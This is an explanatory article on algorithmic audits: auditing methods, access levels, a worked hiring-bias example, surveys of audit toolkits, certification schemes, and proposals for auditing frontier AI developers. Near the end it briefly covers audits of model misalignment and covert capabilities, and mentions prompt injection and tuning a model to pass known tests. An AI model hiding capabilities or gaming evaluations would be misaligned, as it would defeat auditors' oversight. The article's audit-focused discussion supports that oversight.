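# Algorithmic audit toolkits and their yardsticks: what they measure and when their results can be compared

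## What an algorithmic audit is and what its result consists of

An algorithmic audit assesses an algorithmic system, or the organisation behind it, against stated expectations so that someone can be held accountable for the outcome. Such systems may shortlist job applicants, rank posts in a feed, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, match faces to photographs or write text on request. Developers audit their own products, while regulators, consultancies, academics and journalists audit products made by others. Some auditors use a toolkit, which is software that computes audit measures from data or a system's outputs, and others follow a framework, which is a written procedure or set of criteria. A yardstick is a measure or written criterion together with the threshold or rule for judging it. The several hundred available toolkits and frameworks apply different yardsticks, so two careful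 auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

### From paired tests to algorithms

The method grew out of research on racial discrimination in the United States, whose history *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces back to the 1940s and 1950s. Civil rights had no statutory protection then, so civic groups had to rely on persuasion and worked with researchers to gather evidence. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person tests of the housing market, which community groups and local researchers carried out. These paired tests presented landlords and sellers with cases that differed only in a signal of group membership, here the tester's race. The results showed discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country and influenced federal policy.

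Because even well-matched testers differ in ways a researcher cannot see, and many applications had moved online by the 2000s, researchers turned to written applications from invented people. In the best-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, and the supposedly Black applicants received markedly fewer callbacks. Written applications gave researchers more control and larger samples, but less information about what happens after the callback. Of more than 100 employment studies that Lincoln Quillian and colleagues later analysed, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback.

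In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed five methods for auditing online platforms, which Bandy (2021) summarises in *Problematic Machine Behavior*. Researchers can read the code, collect outputs through systematic queries, write programs that impersonate users ("sock puppets"), let such programs act on the live system, where they may affect real users, or hire real users as testers. Two later studies made algorithmic audits widely known. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of a risk score for people under arrest alleged racial bias, and Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study examined unequal accuracy in commercial face analysis. Of the 62 audits in Bandy's review, 21 dealt mainly with discrimination and 29 with distortion, such as search results that favour certain news outlets.

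### What counts as an audit

Vecchione and colleagues observe that almost any empirical study of an algorithm may now be called an audit. Definitions differ mainly in how much they require of the auditor. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators work together, requires little. Its *Auditing algorithms* (2022) uses "audit" for anything from a check of policy documents to an inspection of code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) requires criteria that exist before the audit starts. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), which is modelled on financial auditing, also requires an external auditor who has no conflicts of interest and has formal access to the system. Requiring formal access would exclude many of the journalistic and academic investigations that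 gave the field its name.

A benchmark run puts a system through a fixed set of test items and reports a score, which does not amount to an audit even on a loose definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. A benchmark score is an evaluation and can serve as evidence in an audit. However, a score of 91 per cent correct can't be judged a pass or a fail until someone has specified what the system's use requires.

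The distinction between an audit and an impact assessment is less clear. According to Lam and colleagues, an audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, while an impact assessment has an open-ended output, such as a ranked list of risks. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) adds that impact assessments often take place early, to influence a system's design, and try to anticipate its effects on society. But timing alone doesn't distinguish the two, since *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) also describes impact evaluations after launch. Because the terms are used loosely (the DRCF lists impact assessment among the methods of an audit), the form of a report's conclusion is a better indication of which it is than its title.

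In certification, an approved auditor uses an audit to attest that a system is likely to meet a given standard, and others rely on the certificate instead of repeating the work. This requires a standard, but in 2022 the DRCF found that algorithm audits lacked specific rules and standards outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation. Its report concluded that without agreed standards, an audit can offer advice but not assurance. Certificates can also go out of date quickly, because developers retrain some models weekly or even daily, and earlier measurements may no longer hold after retraining.

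### Who audits, and what they may see

An internal auditor belongs to the organisation under audit. A contracted auditor comes from outside but works for that organisation, usually for a fee. An independent auditor, such as a regulator or a journalist, has no contract with it. These labels vary between texts. Cen and Alur call the contracted auditor "external" and the independent one "third-party", while Lam and colleagues accept a paid auditor as independent if there are rigorous safeguards, such as a ban on selling the same client other services. The organisation under audit may therefore have paid for an audit described as "independent". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. These will be contracted auditors in the sense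 used here. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the work.

The auditor's position often limits access, meaning what the auditor may see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these kinds:

- **Black-box access**: the auditor submits inputs and observes outputs.
- **Grey-box access**: the auditor also sees some internal information, for instance the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs.
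- **White-box access**: the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can train it further.
- **Outside-the-box access**: the auditor sees material about the system's development and use, such as documentation, source code, training data and the results of internal tests.

Outside-the-box access is separate from the levels of access to the model itself, because an auditor can read every document without running the model. Brundage and colleagues extend it to board minutes and interviews with staff.

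Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur set black-box access as the minimum. They argue that only the finished model shows how the system behaves, because the same training data or model design can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Casper and colleagues stress that queries miss some faults. Nobody can try every input, so unusual failures stay hidden, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. Cen and Alur partly agree, granting that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions and are not sufficient in every context.

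The access an auditor needs depends on the claim under audit. Outputs are enough to estimate what share of women a hiring tool shortlists, but not to establish that a model has no dormant harmful ability that further training would bring out. In both cases the report has to state what access the auditor had, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether the system has no faults or the auditor was unable to search for them.

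### The parts of a result

An audit result such as "the tool passed" depends on six elements: a target, a claim, data, a measure, a threshold and the auditor's judgement. In an invented example, a company uses software to sort job applications into "invite" and "reject". In one year 200 men and 100 women apply, and the software invites 100 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, is 50 per cent for men and 42 per cent for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so for women it is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. The auditor has set 0.8 as the lowest acceptable ratio, so the tool passes.

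In this audit, the target is the software, the claim is that it selects women and men at similar rates, and the data are one year's applications. The measure is the impact ratio, and the threshold is 0.8. The judgement is that figures from 300 applicants justify a pass. Each row below changes one of these parts.

| Part changed | New choice | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The software together with the recruiters who review its selections | 90 of 200 men and 33 of 100 women get an interview: ratio 0.73 | Fail |
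| Claim | The software recognises qualified women as well as qualified men | It selects 80 of 100 qualified men and 24 of 40 qualified women: ratio 0.75 | Fail |
| Data | The second half of the year only | It selects 50 of 100 men and 18 of 50 women: ratio 0.72 | Fail |
| Measure | The difference between selection rates, with a limit of 5 percentage points | 8 percentage points | Fail |
| Threshold | 0.9 | Ratio 0.84 | Fail |
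| Judgement | No pass until the evidence rules out a ratio below 0.8 | The sample is compatible with ratios from about 0.64 to 1.10 | Fail |

Some parts drag others along. A new claim usually needs a new measure, and a difference needs a threshold on its own scale.

Cen and Alur's treatment of an audit as a hypothesis test helps to explain the last row, which is the least obvious. They write the requirement as a function *g* of the system *f*, and the system complies when *g(f)* ≤ 0. In the example, *g(f)* is 0.8 minus the impact ratio, or −0.04. But that figure comes from a sample with only 100 women, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.64 to 1.10. This is too little evidence to overturn the auditor's starting presumption, whether that is that the system complies or that it doesn't. The presumption also affects how much data companies supply. A company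 does better to hand over little data if its system is presumed to comply, and has reason to supply more if its system is presumed not to. A full test also needs a tolerance, which is the rate of false alarms the auditor will accept, and a model, which is the set of assumptions that connect the sample to the system's general behaviour.

Disputes over real audits are often about one of these parts. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99 per cent confidence setting Amazon recommended for public safety. According to Vecchione and colleagues, the ACLU answered that it had used the product's default of 80 per cent. The two sides disagreed about the target, since Amazon was defending the product as its guidance described it and the ACLU had tested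 it as customers would probably run it.

Other auditing traditions divide a result into similar parts. The European Union's rules for audits of very large online platforms, published on EUR-Lex, define the audited obligation, the audit criteria and the audit evidence separately. The official summary there lists three possible opinions: positive, positive with comments, and negative. According to GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, US government auditors should develop a finding's criteria, condition, cause and effect where relevant. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* describes the condition as the existing situation and the cause as the reason it departs from the criteria. Algorithmic audits that rely on outputs usually establish only the condition because, as the DRCF notes, they can show that a problem exists but generally not why.

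### The two-by-two table

The changed claim in the example needed a fact that selection rates leave out, namely which applicants were really qualified. Setting the software's prediction against the true outcome gives four possible cases. A qualified applicant whom the software selects is a true positive (TP), and one whom it rejects is a false negative (FN). An unqualified applicant whom it selects is a false positive (FP), and one whom it rejects is a true negative (TN). These are the counts for the same 300 people, with one two-by-two table for each group:

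| | Men: qualified | Men: unqualified | Women: qualified | Women: unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 80 (TP) | 20 (FP) | 24 (TP) | 18 (FP) |
| Rejected | 20 (FN) | 80 (TN) | 16 (FN) | 42 (TN) |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Most group measures that toolkits report are calculated from these cells. They differ in which cells they count and, above all, in what they divide by.

| Rate | Meaning | Formula | Men | Women |
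|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the software selects | (TP + FP) / all | 50% | 42% |
| Base rate | Share of all applicants who are qualified | (TP + FN) / all | 50% | 40% |
| True positive rate | Share of qualified applicants whom it selects | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified applicants whom it selects | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 30% |
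| Precision | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 57% |

The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both have the number of true positives as the numerator. For women, the true positive rate is 24 divided by the 40 who were qualified, and precision is 24 divided by the 42 whom the software selected.

An auditor who knows a group's base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate can calculate the other two rates, the selection rate and precision. The selection rate equals the base rate times the true positive rate, plus the remaining share of the group times the false positive rate. For women that is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42. Precision is the first product divided by the selection rate, or 0.24 / 0.42.

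The table is hard to fill in because somebody has to decide what "qualified" means, and a company seldom learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. ProPublica could compare predicted with actual reoffending because it had two years of records. An auditor who has only the decisions and each applicant's group can compute the selection rate but none of the other four measures.

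## Finding a tool among several hundred

Auditors can choose from hundreds of ready-made tools, but most help only with deciding what to expect of a system or measuring how it performs. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) lists 390 tools and reports interviews with 35 practitioners about the ones they used. It counts any software, service, framework or other resource for audit work as a tool, so its list mixes toolkits with written frameworks.

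### The survey of 390 tools

The team began in August 2022 with academic audits, news reports, government documents, law firm reports and existing lists, which yielded 148 tools. The researchers already knew more than half of these from their own work. By October 2022, they had added 181 more through keyword searches on Google and GitHub, a code-sharing site, and through links from tools already on the list. They added another 61 by September 2023. They searched in English, and a few trials in other languages turned up nothing new, so the list consists mainly of tools from Western organisations.

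The researchers then sorted the tools by the stage of an audit at which someone would use them.

| Stage | What an auditor does at this stage | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finds systems to audit and harms to look for | AI Incident Database | 45 |
| Standards identification and management | Decides which principles and norms to apply | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist | 194 |
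| Transparency infrastructure | Examines a model or data through access that its owner provides | Google's AI Test Kitchen | 13 |
| Data collection | Gathers evidence of the system's behaviour independently | Selenium, which automates a web browser | 43 |
| Performance analysis | Measures and explains the system's behaviour | Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit | 126 |
| Audit communication | Presents the results to a wider audience | Google's Facets, which visualises datasets | 2 |
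| Advocacy | Organises a response to the harms found | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub | 14 |

These counts come from the paper's summary table. The paper's running text gives slightly lower figures for every stage except communication, for example 184 tools for standards and 116 for performance analysis. Both sets add up to more than 390 because one tool can belong to several stages.

The standards tools are mostly documents, including 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists or similar self-assessments. Only 8 per cent of the standards tools, about 15, contain code or data. Many also lack a yardstick, since a statement that AI should be fair gives neither a measure nor a threshold. One auditor from a civil society group, worried by how readily lawmakers were writing audits into policy, asked, "What are we auditing for?" Most of the software for computing a measure is listed under performance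 analysis, where 63 tools deal with accuracy or safety, 33 with explaining a model's behaviour and 27 with fairness.

Only two tools help with communicating results, and both visualise datasets. The researchers found no public registry of audit reports, so anyone comparing a result with earlier audits has to find them one by one. They also found nothing designed for cleaning and organising audit data, although one government auditor put 90 per cent of the work into figuring out what the tables and columns meant and whether to join them. The team searched hardest where it had the fewest examples, so the shortage at some stages is unlikely to come from a lack of searching.

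### What auditors use in practice

Auditors use ready-made tools more often than standardised procedures. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people in and around the field. Ojewale and colleagues cite the survey as showing that 62 per cent of practitioners used existing tools, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, while 7 per cent used a standardised framework for the whole audit. The 62 per cent includes everyone except the 38 per cent who said they used no ready-made tool.

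Both percentages are based on fewer people than the survey's 152 respondents. Only 56 of them had ever taken part in an audit, and several questions about audit practice drew between 43 and 46 answers. With so few answers, 7 per cent is three or four people. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but the later interviews support the same general conclusion.

Ojewale and colleagues interviewed people at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. Many had built their own tools, some because existing software complicated their work or could not handle data on millions of users a day. One internal auditor gave a different reason. Because the team had built the testing infrastructure, nobody in the organisation could easily get a second opinion elsewhere, and the team's verdicts carried more weight. This also makes the verdicts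 harder for others to check.

Auditors also seldom publish the methods they develop themselves. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four linked to results. Several said confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing this material.

A published tool is easier to inspect, but it may never have been shown to work. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools and found that only 36.3 per cent came with any evidence that their makers had checked them for usability or effectiveness, even though a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. Existing evaluations tend to test whether people can use the tool. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37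 publications on evaluating these tools and found that most did not address whether the tools changed how developers build AI.

### The assumptions inside a toolkit

A toolkit also reflects its makers' decisions about what to look for. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) studied 27 AI ethics toolkits, chosen from 57 candidates for variety and for signs that practitioners used them. Technology companies helped produce 16 of them. Most were for technical staff, and they treated ethics largely as work an individual developer or data scientist could do on a model.

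Many of the same toolkits call for involving people whom the system might harm. Microsoft's Harms Modeling toolkit, for example, lists marginalised populations among those to consider but, like the others, gives little guidance on how to find them or work with them. An auditor who follows such a toolkit closely may measure the model well and still miss a harm that only its users would notice. The sample dates from 2021 and is too small and too deliberately varied to show how common this lack of guidance is across all toolkits.

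Audit-AI, another toolkit in the sample, has built-in measures of bias and a built-in cut-off for statistical significance, both taken from the practice of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law. Wong and colleagues point out that its makers don't question in the documentation whether this definition of fairness suits other countries or decisions outside employment. A French lender could run the software on its loan data without getting an error message, but it would be judging its lending by the norms of American hiring.

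### Why there are so many

Part of the reason is that systems differ in what they produce. Stanford HAI, a university institute, describes the finalists of its competition in *AI Audit Challenge 2023 Finalists*. One finalist, HateCheck, is a set of more than 36,000 test cases in 11 languages for software that detects hate speech. Another, FACIA, checks image generators by comparing the apparent gender and skin lightness of the people they depict in different occupations. Neither would be useful for the other's task. The entrants also ranged from IBM researchers to university groups, a British hospital team and a non-governmental organisation, and each had its own problem to solve.

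New laws create demand for more tools. Recent additions to the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a public list kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), include a 13-point checklist for companies in Qatar, a software kit for record-keeping under South Korea's AI Basic Act, and a dataset that matches obligations in the European Union's AI Act to the evidence an auditor would expect. Laws that set a goal without a method give developers even more room to propose their own techniques. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the EU act treats explainability as essential but doesn't specify how to achieve it for an audit.

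Some toolkit makers also have a commercial interest. Credo AI, another Stanford finalist, gives away an assessment toolkit that connects to the governance platform it sells. In the survey by Ojewale and colleagues, 30 per cent of performance analysis tools were proprietary, compared with 22 per cent of all tools. If the makers of a proprietary tool don't publish its method, outsiders can't check how it produced a number. Commercial firms also built three quarters of the transparency infrastructure, which several interviewees distrusted because the company under audit decides what it shows them.

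Some of the tools repeat other tools' calculations. The AI Bias Auditing Tool, which joined the OECD's list in November 2026, lets a beginner upload a spreadsheet and then uses Fairlearn to calculate the difference between groups' selection rates. Running both programs on the same data with the same settings would repeat one calculation, so matching results would not be independent confirmation.

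### Current catalogues and old software

The OECD's catalogue is the largest of the recent lists. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) counted 938 entries in it on 17 July 2025, of which 24 were trust or quality marks, meaning labels for systems or organisations that meet set criteria. The catalogue gained at least 20 more entries between 12 October and 12 November 2026. The lists count different things, so they don't show that the supply of audit tools more than doubled after 2023.

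| List | Date | Entries | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | September 2023 | 390 | Any resource for audit work |
| Kuehnert and colleagues | Published February 2025 | 226 | Practical tools from the research literature, except those for governments or policymakers |
| OECD, as counted by Papademas and colleagues | July 2025 | 938 | Almost anything that could make AI more trustworthy, including training courses |

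A later abstract on the first of these surveys, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, puts its total at over 400, a much smaller rise.

Papademas and colleagues found that the OECD's entries concentrated on transparency, fairness and robustness, with few on explainability, digital security or environmental impact. The security gap may be closing, as at least five of the 20 entries from autumn 2026 deal with security. One is a test environment for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document that an AI assistant will read.

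A tool's presence in the catalogue is weak evidence of its quality. The secretariat checks submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but the OECD doesn't vet or endorse the tools themselves. Makers and third parties submit tools, and an automated search adds popular projects from GitHub. According to the OECD, ChatGPT assigns some of the labels users filter by, such as a tool's purpose and target users, and a review follows.

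None of these surveys counted how many of the older tools are still maintained. The OECD's policy is to remove entries that go two years without an update, but someone can update an entry without updating the code. A recent upload date doesn't mean the tool is recent either. TrustLLM, a toolkit for testing language models, appeared at a conference in 2024 and entered the catalogue in October 2026. Ojewale and colleagues collected GitHub activity for 98 tools, mainly how often people had copied, bookmarked or raised issues about each one, but these counts measure popularity more than maintenance.

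Their interviewees saw maintenance as a burden on auditors, and one suggested giving tools expiry dates. Tools that collect data from online platforms are especially fragile because a change to the platform can break them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with a tool called Ad Observer. Before relying on any tool, an auditor should check its latest release, whether anyone responds to bug reports, and who is responsible for it. It helps if the tool has a durable host, such as the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software and hosts AI Fairness 360.

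### Questions that narrow the choice

Practitioners told Ojewale and colleagues that they wanted more tools and help choosing between them. Five questions will rule out most of the tools, as the earlier example of a company that uses software to sort job applications can show.

The right tool depends on the type of system being audited. The company's software makes a yes-or-no decision about each person, so a toolkit that compares selection rates between groups will fit. Auditing a chatbot, which makes no such decision, requires a set of test prompts and a rule for scoring the replies.

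The choice of tool depends on what the audit is for. If the company wants to know whether its software favours men, it needs a measurement. If its board wants to know whether staff would notice and correct such a fault, the auditor needs a written framework for examining procedures and responsibilities. If nobody yet knows what might be going wrong, incident databases and reports from applicants are a better start than either.

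The auditor's access limits the choice of tool. An outsider who sees only outputs can't use a tool that needs the model's weights. If the company refuses to supply even outputs, the auditor has to collect them, for instance from applicants who volunteer their results. Automated collection on online platforms may breach the terms of service and, in the United States, expose the auditor to a claim under an anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A federal court ruled in 2020 that research into algorithmic discrimination doesn't violate the act, but a journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that courts remained divided and the threat persisted.

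The choice of tool depends on what data exist and how large the groups are. A company that doesn't know which applicants were qualified can drop every tool that needs true outcomes. When the same researchers asked Alex Vaughan, chief science officer of the candidate screening company pymetrics, about transgender and intersex people, he said sample size was a real problem for very small groups.

It makes sense to establish who must accept the result before comparing software, because the answer can override the other selection criteria. If a law prescribes the measure, as New York City's does for hiring tools, the auditor can rule out any toolkit that can't compute it. Otherwise, the auditor should agree the measure and threshold with the client or regulator before anyone sees the results.

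## Auditing an organisation against written criteria

A board or regulator that wants to know whether a company would notice and correct a fault in its software usually uses a list of written requirements as the yardstick. One requirement might be that someone has checked the software for bias, and another that a named manager is responsible for the result. The auditor decides whether the organisation meets each requirement, mainly from documents, records and interviews. The evidence may include a calculation such as the impact ratio, but often the requirement is only that someone has done the calculation.

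Five examples show how much these methods vary. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published a procedure for audits inside a company in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), and Lam and colleagues designed the "criterion audit" for outside auditors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, against which organisations can be certified. Singapore's AI Verify combines a checklist with testing software.

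| Method | What the assessor examines | Evidence that counts | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | A product before launch and the team's work on it | Design documents, interviews and the auditors' own tests | Employees outside the product team | A risk analysis and a plan for repairs |
| Criterion audit | A system and the organisation's controls over it | The organisation's documents, once the auditor has verified them | An independent outside auditor | Pass or fail |
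| NIST framework | An organisation's handling of AI risks | Whatever the organisation chooses to record | Usually the organisation itself | No official verdict |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's policies and routines for AI | Records and interviews that show staff following the routines | A certification body | A three-year certificate |
| AI Verify | One AI system and the process around it | Process documents and software test results | The company, or a tester it hires | A report with no official pass mark |

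### An audit inside the company

Raji and colleagues, most of whom then worked at Google, wanted companies to find faults while they could still change or abandon a product. Their procedure has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors review what the product is for and whom it might harm, and confirm which of the company's ethical principles apply to it.
2. Mapping: they find out who is responsible for which part of the product and interview those people about how they work.
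3. Artifact collection: they list the documents that ought to exist and gather them. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which records how a dataset came about.
4. Testing: they try to make the product fail, and rate each possible failure by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage, work out repairs with the product team and write a summary report.

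An auditor who finds that nobody wrote a datasheet has learned something about the team before running any tests. Internal auditors can also see code, data and meeting notes that an outsider might never get. But they judge the product against the company's own principles, and managers can launch it whatever the auditors recommend. A favourable summary means that the auditors found no failure they considered serious enough to stop the launch. An outsider with different principles might disagree, but would probably never see the summary, because the procedure doesn't require the company to publish it.

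### An audit by an outsider

A criterion audit takes its requirements from a law or a published standard. Lam and colleagues define the criteria as conditions that an auditor can observe or verify, and the system complies only if it satisfies all of them. "The company takes bias seriously" wouldn't qualify, since two auditors could read it differently. One of their requirements is that the person accountable for bias has influence over product changes, which an auditor can check against a committee's charter or a record of past decisions.

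The auditor first learns how the system works and which procedures surround it. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms an initial opinion and asks for more evidence where there is too little. The auditor then checks that the evidence is true, for instance by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor publishes a report with the finding on every criterion and an overall outcome, which is also recorded in a certificate. The company may see the report before publication, but only to point out factual errors or important omissions.

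In this version the company tests its own system and the auditor reviews the work. Lam and colleagues also allow auditors to run the tests themselves, and concede that this may better prevent rubber-stamping. They prefer to have the company do the testing because it is cheaper for companies that already have internal audit teams, and because auditors who run the tests end up judging their own work. The drawback is that the auditor depends on tests designed by the company under audit.

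The worked example is a set of 14 criteria for hiring tools under New York City's law. Eight concern the analysis of selection rates, three concern governance and three concern the company's risk assessment. Auditors should use the findings from each part in the others. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, the auditor of the selection rates should ask whether the company's definition of "selected" accounts for this.

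One criterion requires the company to disclose its impact ratios, but none of the 14 sets a minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 could pass. A pass means that the company did the analysis competently and that somebody is answerable for acting on it.

All the authors work for BABL AI, a for-profit company that has used this framework for bias audits since 2022, so they benefit if such audits become more common. They nevertheless acknowledge that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and that companies can shop around for a favourable opinion. They also acknowledge that an audit firm with stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose clients to one without them.

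### Frameworks, certificates and test reports

NIST published its framework in January 2023. It groups 72 desired outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. The framework doesn't prescribe a measure or threshold for this, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST issues no certificates, so a company that announces its "alignment" with the framework is usually giving its own opinion. An outsider can check the claim only if the company says which outcomes it adopted and what evidence it has for each. NIST is updating the framework, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, so the text may change.

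ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to control its work with AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where data came from. The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. It also decides which departments and products the management system covers, so anyone relying on a certificate should read the scope printed on it.

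Companies hire certification bodies to audit them, as ISO doesn't issue certificates. These bodies follow the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and, since July 2025, additional rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006, which cover matters such as what auditors must know about AI. The auditors first read the company's documentation, then use records and interviews to check that staff follow it. The company must fix any major nonconformity, such as a missing risk assessment process, before it can get the certificate, but a minor one requires only a credible plan. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return every year. A certification body can't certify a management system on which it has recently advised the client, although the client still pays for the audit. National accreditation bodies supervise many certification bodies, but unaccredited firms also sell certificates.

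A certificate shows that the routines exist and that the auditors found people following them in the sample they checked. It provides very little information about error rates, because the standard sets no limit on them and doesn't require the auditors to run the model.

AI Verify examines the system's behaviour more directly. The company answers a series of process checks with documentary evidence, then runs software tests for fairness, explainability and robustness on its own model and data. These tests were made for conventional models that sort cases or predict numbers, and Singapore offers other tools for generative AI. Its developers state that AI Verify doesn't set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is free from bias. The company chooses the test data and the fairness measure, so how much a good report reveals about the system depends on those choices.

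### One firm, three results

Suppose the firm in the earlier example undergoes ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a criterion audit and an AI Verify test in the same month. Its software selected 50 per cent of male and 42 per cent of female applicants. The firm has an AI policy, a risk register and a head of AI risk who reports to the board every quarter. The head of AI risk can advise the product team but can't make it change anything.

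The certification body samples a year of the firm's records. The firm had identified unequal selection as a risk, set 0.8 as its lowest acceptable impact ratio and reviewed the figure every quarter. Two training records are missing, which is a minor nonconformity. The firm agrees to correct this and gets the certificate.

The criterion auditor applies the 14 criteria for hiring tools. The firm discloses its ratio of 0.84 and shows its significance calculation. If men and women had the same underlying chance of selection, a gap at least this large would appear in about 19 per cent of samples of this size. The analysis and the risk assessment are both sound. But the person accountable for bias has no influence over changes to the product, so one requirement is unmet and the firm fails the audit.

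Experienced recruiters rate all 300 applications by hand so that AI Verify can compare the software's choices with a "true" answer. As in the earlier two-by-two table, the software is 20 percentage points less likely to select a qualified woman than a qualified man. This gap is twice the 10-point limit the firm had set itself. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2 per cent of the time.

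All three results can be correct. The certification body found that the firm follows its routines, the criterion auditor found that its head of AI risk lacks authority, and the software test found that the software rejects 40 per cent of qualified women. If the board gives the head of AI risk a veto, the firm can pass the criterion audit while the software still rejects just as many qualified women. Retraining the software might correct this without affecting the certificate.

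Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) explain in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that the evidence in an aircraft audit has to come from the same level as the requirement, so a possible fault in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. By the same rule, the hiring firm can't use its certificate to answer a rejected applicant who alleges bias, and its board can't rely on a good test result to show that anyone would catch the next fault.

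### Levels of assurance for frontier developers

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are harder to audit because some of the possible harms, such as theft of a model or an accident during internal use, can occur before any customer uses the product. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing the whole company. The auditor would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

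Auditors will get different amounts of access, so the proposal uses AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
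| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The level indicates how reliable the audit is, not how well the company performed. A highly critical report at AAL-2 would be more reliable than a very favourable one at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change, for instance after a model update.

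Several of the more than 40 authors have a stake in the idea, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models, and of UL Solutions, a commercial testing and certification company. Methods for such broad audits are also immature. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 works on auditing how AI systems interact with other components, other systems and their surroundings. Nearly two thirds proposed or outlined an approach instead of applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues also cite a finding that 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3 per cent target the full system.

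### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The *Risk Report* (2026) that the AI developer Anthropic published in August on its own models gives an idea of the material such an auditor has to judge. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, rests on eight main claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and claim 7 is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. An auditor can judge how convincing such claims are, but can't tick them off like the existence of a risk register.

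Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. METR is a non-profit, but it needs the companies' consent for anything that isn't public.

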